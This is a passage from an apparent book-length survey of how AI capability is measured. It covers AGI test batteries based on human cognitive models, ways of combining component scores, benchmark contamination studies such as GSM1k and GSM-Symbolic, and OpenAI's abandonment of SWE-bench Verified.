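One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the most convincing tasks are often hard to turn into a benchmark. For instance, a car might have to read a road sign it has never seen and react correctly while driving. A system that could do most of this but not all would fail. The commenter suggested scoring the steps separately, but acknowledged that this would mean a lot of work for the designers and for developers who had to connect their systems to many different tasks.

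Another commenter worried about keeping the tasks secret. They had decided against contributing a test to BIG-bench, a large public collection, because they feared developers would optimise for it. An event that used private tasks would still have to send them to the companies whose models it was testing, so the first test of a model could give its developer a copy of the questions. The commenter suggested that companies could agree not to record the questions.

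## Test batteries for AI modelled on human cognitive abilities

Nobody has a complete list of intellectual tasks from which to draw a test, but psychologists have spent a century sorting human abilities into groups, and several AI researchers have based tests on those groups. An early attempt was the Cognitive Decathlon, which the psychologist Shane Mueller and colleagues designed in the mid-2000s for a US defence research programme on brain-like AI. They planned to give machines and people the same laboratory tasks, such as visual search and navigation, but the programme ended before any machine took the full test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) presents a more ambitious battery, which gives an AI system an "AGI score" out of 100.

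### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The battery follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, the standard classification of human cognitive abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a pattern or recalling a list of words. The middle level contains the broad abilities, which include reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, memory and speed. The top level is the general factor (g). The model is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who separated reasoning from acquired knowledge, and John Carroll, who worked out the three levels in a 1993 survey of earlier studies.

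Psychologists found these groups with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding sets of tests on which the same people tend to do well. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major IQ tests that an examiner gives to one person at a time now follow the model, explicitly or implicitly.

Factor analysis depends on differences between people. If all adults are about equally good at something, such as recognising a chair, no factor for it will appear, however hard it is for a machine. A list of abilities derived this way may therefore omit some that people share.

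### The ten components and how they earn points

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They split these abilities into ten components worth ten points each, and split each component into smaller parts, most worth one or two points. Only a system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

| Component | Example of a task or standard | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
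|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top grades in school exams in two sciences | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Over 95% on a benchmark of arithmetic word problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Beat 90% of people on matrix puzzles | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | At least 85% on dual n-back, two steps back | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
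| Long-term memory retrieval | Invent answers to fewer than 5% of obscure factual questions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell whether an animated scene is physically possible | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most of the parts have a pass mark. In science, for instance, a model gets one point if it would earn the top grade in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points if it would earn it in two or more. The grades are for Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit.

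To test whether a model can find rules, Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's matrix puzzles, presented as pictures and as written descriptions. On each form, a model earns one point if it reaches the human median and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. Raven's contributes at most four points out of 100, although it is one of the best single tests of general intelligence in people. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that its close connection with other abilities in people may not hold for AI systems. They also give the battery's ten components equal weight, because nobody knows which of them matter most in a machine.

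The battery is a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. It specifies a benchmark and a pass mark for some tasks, but graders can use better tests when they become available. That should help the definition outlast any one benchmark, but it also makes scores harder to compare. Two people grading the same model may choose different questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the two totals may differ.

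A score of 100 is a higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests. It requires competition-level algebra, some university calculus and a top-tenth score on Raven's puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score describes someone who has mastered every area, not simply someone with a degree. A person with a more ordinary education would fall short of AGI on this scale, but the paper does not estimate by how much, because nobody gave the whole battery to a sample of people.

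### Where GPT-5 gained and lost points

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 28 of the other 70. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". Of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4, ten points come from vision and hearing and seven from reasoning. GPT-4 scored zero on vision and hearing because the version they graded could not take in pictures or sound. Adding these senses makes a system more versatile, but it is a different kind of progress from improving its reasoning.

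Long-term memory storage is the only component on which both models scored zero. An examiner might teach the model a secret code, give it 48 hours' worth of other material, and then ask it to use the code in a new session. Neither model could do this, because neither kept anything from one session to the next. Some users worked around this by pasting everything relevant into a single long conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability compensates for a missing one, and say it fails when a task accumulates days or weeks of material.

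Other low scores are harder to interpret. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who also worked on the AGI score, and Laura Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles described in words than on the same puzzles shown as pictures. They conclude that the models could mostly do the reasoning but had trouble seeing the shapes. A tester who used only the pictures would have underestimated the models' reasoning. But the verbal descriptions may also help by picking out the features that matter, which a solver has to do unaided in the original puzzle.

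Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On one set of spatial problems, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent a year later, compared with 88.9 per cent for the average person. They think only memory storage needs a breakthrough. Khoja estimated a 50 per cent chance that a publicly released model would have an AGI score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident of this.

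Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-5, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the battery still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Claims about the newer models have mostly used looser standards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, largely agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

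### How to combine ten scores into one

The AGI score is a sum, so a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Suppose system A scores 60 per cent on each of the ten components, while system B scores 100 per cent on six and zero on the other four. Both average 60 per cent, although only A can do something in every area.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, this is

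M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the lowest scores, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The formula is undefined when p is 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

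A's geometric mean is the tenth root of 60¹⁰, or 60. B's is 0, because a single score of zero makes the whole product zero. System C in the table below has no zeros, and its arithmetic mean is also 60, from five scores of 100 and five of 20.

| Exponent p | A: ten scores of 60 | B: six of 100, four of 0 | C: five of 100, five of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 36 | 52 |
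| 0 (geometric mean) | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| −0.5 | 60 | 0 | 38 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 60 | 0 | 33 |
| Average over all exponents from −1 to 1 | 60 | 16 | 45 |

Fourati proposes the last row as a measure of general intelligence. It avoids having to pick a single exponent, and in symbols it is

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ M_p dp, with p running from −1 to 1

The AUC is the area under the curve of M_p plotted against p. A balanced system such as A has a flat curve and keeps its ordinary average, while an uneven system loses points as p falls. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent. Fourati started from an earlier total of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point above the later total, but this makes little difference to the result.

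Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, even though its score for memory storage is zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The 16 per cent depends on that number, and making it a thousand times smaller would halve the result without any change in what GPT-5 can do. With a true zero, the combined measure falls only from 24 to about 22 per cent.

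In support of the measure, Fourati notes that 24 per cent is much closer than 58 per cent to the scores of about 10 and 18 per cent that two versions of GPT-5 got on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because a percentage depends on how hard the questions are, so two tests can give similar percentages without measuring the same thing.

### Should strengths offset weaknesses?

The case against offsetting is that many jobs need several abilities at once. An assistant running a month-long project needs to remember on Friday what was agreed on Monday, and skill at calculus won't make up for forgetting it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare intelligence to an engine whose worst parts limit its power, and warn that a system could reach an AGI score of 90 with no long-term memory. Under Fourati's measure, nine perfect scores and a true zero would give only about 36.

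Fourati also appeals to human psychology, where abilities correlate and a severe weakness in one area often goes with wider difficulties. But IQ is usually calculated by adding up scores on different tests, which lets strengths offset weaknesses. This causes little trouble for people because the correlations make uneven profiles like B's rare. AI systems can have such profiles, so the choice of formula matters far more for them.

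People can work around severe weaknesses, however. A deaf person could score zero on auditory processing and still be highly intelligent, but a geometric mean would give that person an overall score of zero. A machine might make up for poor memory by keeping good notes. Whether a strength can compensate for a weakness depends on the task, so no single exponent is right for every task.

A geometric mean also requires a true zero point, which the AGI score does not have. A model at the 49th percentile on Raven's gets no points for that part, although it has solved about as many puzzles as a typical person. GPT-5 got no points for the card-sorting part of on-the-spot reasoning, in which the test-taker has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. That part is worth only one point. In Fourati's calculations, GPT-5's score for reasoning as a whole is 70 per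 cent on the ordinary average but 5 per cent on an unweighted geometric mean of the five parts, and it would be wrong to conclude from the lower figure that GPT-5 could hardly reason.

The dispute matters less near the top of the scale. A system with 95 points out of 100 must have at least five out of ten on every component, because the other nine can contribute no more than 90. A score of 57 leaves much more room for high scores on some components to offset low scores on others. It is also misleading to describe GPT-5, which scored 57, as 57 per cent of the way to AGI, because the remaining points may be much harder to gain than those it already has.

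Publishing the ten scores separately avoids most of these problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting them along with the total. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer can set a minimum for each component, as the harder of the two Metaculus questions does for each subject in its knowledge test.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework that has no total score. In it, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier batteries, including the AGI score, do not cover the full range of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. The second criticism is largely fair. Hendrycks and colleagues use human results for some pass marks, but those results come from separate studies of different groups.

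The framework divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception;
- generation, which covers speech, text and physical or computer actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse.

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties to work together.

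This list draws on experiments and brain research as well as on statistical studies of test scores. Unlike the AGI score, it does not treat mathematics and reading as separate faculties. It includes movement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills. It also does not count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and the network connection, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it on every task.

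They propose testing in three steps:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, an independent body should check both the tasks and the results, and the tasks should vary in difficulty and format.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and who represent the wider population.
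3. For each faculty, work out what share of these people the system outperforms, and present the ten results as a profile.

The varied formats guard against practice with a single format. In the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied, new questions alone did not reveal such practice. If a model's results for one faculty differ widely between formats, there is reason to suspect that training for a format raised some of them.

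Percentiles also give the scores a clear meaning, but beating the median person on all ten faculties is much harder than being a typical person. If every pair of faculties correlated at .5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Each score can be treated as the sum of a part shared by all ten and a part of its own, with all eleven parts equally variable. A person is above the median on everything only if the shared part, with its sign reversed, is the smallest of the eleven numbers, and each number is equally likely to be the smallest. Ten people in eleven would fail this standard, even though they have general intelligence. It can serve as a demanding goal for AI, but a system that narrowly misses it on one faculty may still be as general as most people.

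Testers also have to decide how much of a system to test, because the result depends partly on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off outside tools such as internet search in their memory tests. Burnell and colleagues would normally test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but a history quiz still does not measure memory if those taking it can search the web.

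The framework describes how to test a system, but the three profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In other areas, they judged many otherwise good tests unreliable because the questions are public. They said they were working with academic researchers to build private replacements. Nobody can draw up a full profile of a real system until such tests exist for every faculty.

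### Do human abilities fit machines?

The most basic objection to both batteries is that machine abilities may not divide up the way human ones do. CHC treats finding a rule as a single narrow ability, but the models' scores on Raven's puzzles depended heavily on whether they got the puzzles in words or pictures. Similarly, GPT-5 could read and write much faster than any person but was slow at simple tasks with sounds and images, so a single score for speed combines two very different results.

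Statistical studies have not yet settled how the abilities of AI systems divide up. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks. But all five test knowledge, mathematics, science or programming, so they could not have revealed a separate ability to remember last week's conversation or follow a tune.

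Both groups anticipate the objection. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test has to start with them. Burnell and colleagues think that some human faculties will probably not matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities people lack. They say their framework covers only what a system can do, not how it does it, and they expect to revise the list.

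These replies work if the battery is a checklist. If people can remember a new colleague's name for two days and a system can't, the system lacks something people have, whatever the structure of its abilities. The replies are less convincing when someone uses the results to predict performance on other tasks. In people, recalling a story and recalling instructions from a manager draw on related abilities, so a test of one is evidence about the other. In a machine, somebody would have to check whether the two are related. A developer could in principle assemble a system that passes a long checklist the way Sanghi and Dowe's small program passed IQ tests.

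What goes on the checklist is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues include popular culture but leave out movement, and they note that their examples are in English and centred on the United States. Dividing a subject more finely gives it more weight. For example, three of their ten components cover memory, counting working memory, while only small parts of other components cover social understanding.

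For GPT-5, at least, these choices affect the total much less than the way the scores are combined. Leaving out any one of the ten components and averaging the other nine gives a score between 52 and 63 per cent. All ten scores together give 57 per cent as an average, 24 per cent on Fourati's measure and zero as a true geometric mean. Adding abilities that are missing from the list could change the total more than leaving one out, but nobody can calculate the effect without testing them.

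### Public exams and films the model has not seen

Another objection is that language models may have seen the questions in training. A reader commenting on *A Definition of AGI* on GreaterWrong estimated that about 30 per cent of the example problems come from official AP sample papers from around 2014, and thought models had almost certainly been trained on them. The estimate is rough, but the battery does use AP exams to test much of general knowledge, and well-known public benchmarks to test mathematics and common sense.

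Hendrycks and colleagues expected this problem. They accuse some AI companies of training on material very similar to the tests, and they make many of the points conditional on checks for memorisation. Graders should reword the questions, or use similar ones that the model has not seen, and see whether its score falls. This is a sensible defence against contamination but a weaker one against practice with the format. A stronger check would test the same science in an unfamiliar format, such as asking the model to find the mistakes in a student's laboratory report.

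The same reader tried some of the sample questions for long films on a DeepSeek model that had not seen the films. One asks whether a dwarf in *Avengers: Infinity War* is taller than Rocket Raccoon and taller than Thor, and the model answered correctly in two of three attempts. For a film about Mark Twain, it correctly named Satan as the main character of a frightening scene, but said each time that he squashed a cat, when it was a cow. It got a question about *Wicked* wrong all three times. For a *Star Wars* question, it misidentified the film as another in the series, but answered correctly once told which one was meant.

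So a model could earn some credit for watching films by guessing, without watching any. The reader's conclusion that the whole battery has fundamental problems goes too far, because long films account for one point out of 100, the questions are only examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that answering them does not prove a system can do the task. But anyone who grades a model on questions like these will give it too much credit unless they allow for guessing.

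Graders can measure the problem by asking the questions twice, first without the film and then with it. If a model gets 50 per cent right without the film and 60 per cent with it, the film has helped with only a tenth of the questions. An unreleased film that nobody has written about would be better still, because the model could not have read the plot in its training data. Even then, some questions give away their answers. Most people would guess that a character described as a dwarf is shorter than Thor, so a good question about that film is one where the obvious guess is wrong.

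## Language models given a second version of a familiar exam

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for memorisation by giving a model similar questions that it has not seen. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for an entire exam, GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. Developers can train on roughly 7,500 of them, and the other 1,319 serve as the test. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The problems require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

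By June 2024 the best models scored over 95 per cent. But the test questions had been public for years, so it was impossible to tell from the scores how much the models had benefited from seeing them.

### Writing a matching exam

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new exam, GSM1k. People wrote all of its problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems of similar difficulty and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Of 2,108 candidate problems, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer independently, and 1,375 of those passed a quality review. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the researchers then discarded another 170 problems to keep the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, which left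 1,205.

To check that the two exams matched, the researchers showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them to spot the new one. They picked correctly 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. The new exam was therefore probably no harder for people, although 14 is a small group. The researchers also tested two language models whose training data predated GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the two exams. This check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems on either exam.

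### Which models' scores fell

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +4 |

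On exams of this length, chance alone can produce a gap of three or four points, so the small changes in the table mean little. But the larger drops form a pattern, with nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families doing worse on the new exam, whatever its size. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both exams.

Even the models with the largest drops had learned much more than the old questions. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, which it could not have done by repeating memorized answers. Yi-6B-Chat dropped eight points, less than a fifth of its GSM8K score.

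The strongest models may have held up because they were good enough at mathematics not to need memorised answers, or because their developers had been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

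But GSM1k has the same format as GSM8K, so practice on short word problems would help with both, like the drilling for Test B in the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied. A stable score on GSM1k is therefore good evidence that a model hasn't memorised answers, but weak evidence that it hasn't practised the format.

Zhang and colleagues finished testing in July 2024, and developers have since replaced all the models they tested. The researchers promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 because they expected school mathematics to be too easy by then to tell new models apart.

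### Had the models memorised the questions?

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text, given what comes before it. Text from its training data tends to get a higher probability than similar text that is new. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how probable each model made the GSM8K test questions, using the average

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th piece of the text and c is the number of characters. Models that gave the questions a higher probability also tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was .36, which means that the two rankings have about 13 per cent of their variation in common.

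Some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grading passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their published training data included a few GSM8K problems.

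So contamination is probably only part of the explanation. A developer can raise a benchmark score without training on the test questions, by collecting training data that resemble them or by choosing whichever version of a model scores best. Choosing the best version can by itself produce a drop on a new exam. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of equal ability, each of which would average 75 per cent in the long run, and reports the one that does best on GSM8K. If the versions' errors are independent, that version will score about 77 per cent through luck, and will probably fall back to about 75 on a new exam.

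### Four explanations of a drop

A lower score on the second version of an exam can have at least four causes, and each would produce a different result in a further comparison.

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model had memorised the old questions | Old and new questions of equal difficulty in the same format | The score falls on the new questions, but not for models that never saw the old ones |
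| It had practised the format | New questions in the old format and in an unfamiliar one | The score holds up in the old format and falls in the unfamiliar one |
| The second version is harder | Scores of people or models that prepared for neither version | Their scores fall too |
| The model is unreliable | Repeated attempts at the same questions | Scores vary about as much between attempts as between versions |

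Several causes can operate at once, so testers usually need an unprepared group for comparison as well. Such a group is hard to find among language models, because every recent one has been trained on a lot of school mathematics. Testers can use people instead, or try to even out the preparation by giving every model the same practice first.

### Changing the names, numbers and clauses

Scale AI spent about $180,000 writing 1,205 new problems and checking them against the old ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper method in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made some versions longer. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute falls after ten minutes. Its longest version adds a second price cut and a discount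 on large bills.

Another version of the exam adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
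|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 75% | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Most of the 25 models did worse when the names and numbers in the questions changed, and each model's score varied from one set of 100 questions to the next. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

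Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that the variation between sets was no larger than chance would produce. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of 100 questions, its score will typically vary by about four points from set to set, and Gemma 2 9B's scores varied by three.

They also argued that the new questions involved harder sums. In the one template that the original paper prints in full, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, whereas the GSM8K question it came from had 62. They estimated that smaller, more realistic numbers would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the sums in that question correctly from 82.1 to 86.6 per cent. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic, but it comes from a single template, and the same may not be true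 of the other 99.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school problem should solve it every time, so a model that fails when only the names change has not understood it. They also checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its answers and found 98.9 per cent correct on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the new questions. For a problem with four equations, that difference would account for only about two points of the eight-point drop in the model's score.

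Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that does not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. They found a statistically significant change in only eight models. They also confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers, which explained the change in about half of those eight. In five of the eight, the change was no longer significant whenever the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt or asked for the solution as computer code. The other 12 may still have had small drops, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a change of two or three points.

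The changes Mirzadeh and colleagues made are hard to interpret for another reason. If only the names change, the answer stays the same, so a memorised answer is still correct. Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer useless but can also make the sums harder. The clearest test of memorisation would use new numbers that are as easy to work with as the old ones.

The irrelevant clause, by contrast, caused drops far too large to be explained by chance or arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine it. Practice with the format is a likely explanation, since models trained on problems in which every number matters may learn to use every number. A few of the altered questions could also confuse people, such as one that asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" several of each. Testing people on the same questions would show how much of the drop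 was due to confusing wording.

### Training a model on the test itself

Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether held-out questions are still a useful check on models trained this way. They made two copies of a small language model, trained one on a benchmark's practice questions and the other on the test questions themselves, and gave both the test. They then calculated

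gap = (score of the copy trained on the test − score of the other copy) / score of the copy trained on the test

With reinforcement learning, training on the test itself gave almost no advantage over training on practice questions. On GSM8K, a model with seven billion parameters scored 91.9 per cent after training on the test and 91.7 per cent after training on the practice questions. On MATH, a harder benchmark, both copies scored 74.0 per cent. When Chen and colleagues instead trained copies to imitate written solutions, the copy trained on the MATH test scored 64.2 per cent and the other 42.0 per cent, both below the 68.8 per cent the model scored before this training.

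Chen and colleagues conclude that the test questions are too similar to the practice questions to show whether a model can generalise. That may be right, but the copy trained on the MATH test still got a quarter of the questions wrong, so it had evidently not memorised the answers. The gap may be tiny partly because reinforcement learning, at least in this amount, is a poor way to memorise a test.

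Two further experiments tested the models on less familiar problems. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 very similar problems and tested them on five sets that were progressively less like the training problems. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two questions and could be chance. But in both sizes of model, the gains shrank steadily as the problems became less similar, which is the usual pattern of near transfer without far transfer.

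In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed a rule of mathematics, for example by telling the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. The larger model's score fell from 74.8 per cent on ordinary problems to 41.2 per cent on the altered ones. In one example they describe, the model ignored the new rule and applied the usual one. Three doctoral students judged about 95 per cent of a sample of the altered problems to be solvable, so faulty questions explain little of the drop. But the published comparison covers only models that had been through reinforcement learning. Without a score from before that training, nobody can tell whether the training caused the weakness. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2025.

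### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Testers don't always have a second version to compare. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which must then pass automatic tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had removed faulty problems from an older one, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

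One reason was that the checks rejected correct answers. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the checks require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a program that fixes the bug in another way fails. In others, the checks test for features that are not in the description.

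The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some of the problems. Google's model could do so when given only a problem's identification number. An earlier clue was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a feature that the project added in a later version.

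These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty problems that the engineers found make up about 16 per cent of the set, so a model that had never seen the problems could hardly score much above 84 per cent, however good it was at programming. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. A model that scored 95 might have been a better programmer or might have remembered what the checks required, and no one could tell which from the score alone. OpenAI's questioning showed that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores. Measuring that would take new problems of equal difficulty, as in GSM1k.

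Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels that benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

### Simple questions, asked again and again

The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). In it, Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details but need the same skill. Each model tried every question six times, and the researchers used these attempts to estimate how often it would answer every question in a family correctly four times in a row.

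| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. Much of the difference between the columns is arithmetic, since a model that answers correctly 97 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The top models did better than that because their mistakes cluster on a few questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

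Kelly and colleagues wrote both the originals and the variants from scratch, so no model had been prepared more for one than for the other. The results therefore show how much scores differ between versions when preparation is not a factor. For the 12 best models, consistency differed by at most 4.5 points between the originals and the variants. A larger gap between the old and new versions of a public exam would be hard to explain by unreliability alone.

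Individual variants can still differ a lot in difficulty. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, although reviewers had checked that all four variants followed the same logic, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one and nearly always solved the other three. A tester who used only that variant as the second version would have concluded that those models did not understand the problem.

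About three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading pictures, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another. The questions on arithmetic, sorting and following rules are the nearest equivalent to GSM1k for current models, and GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 98 per cent of those question families. Models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question, however. In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. These mistakes make up less than 1 per cent of all answers, but many of the questions have no familiar version.

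The scores are probably lower than the models would get on randomly chosen easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People who tried the original questions also made mistakes. They got 91 per cent right, and if their mistakes were independent, they would answer 16 in a row correctly only about one time in five. An employer has good reason to worry about a model that sometimes fails at easy tasks, but occasional mistakes do not show that it lacks general intelligence.

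## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave every model the same extra practice before testing it, because unprepared language models are so hard to find. They compare this to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, so the organisers let everyone train that way.

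### Practice without the test questions

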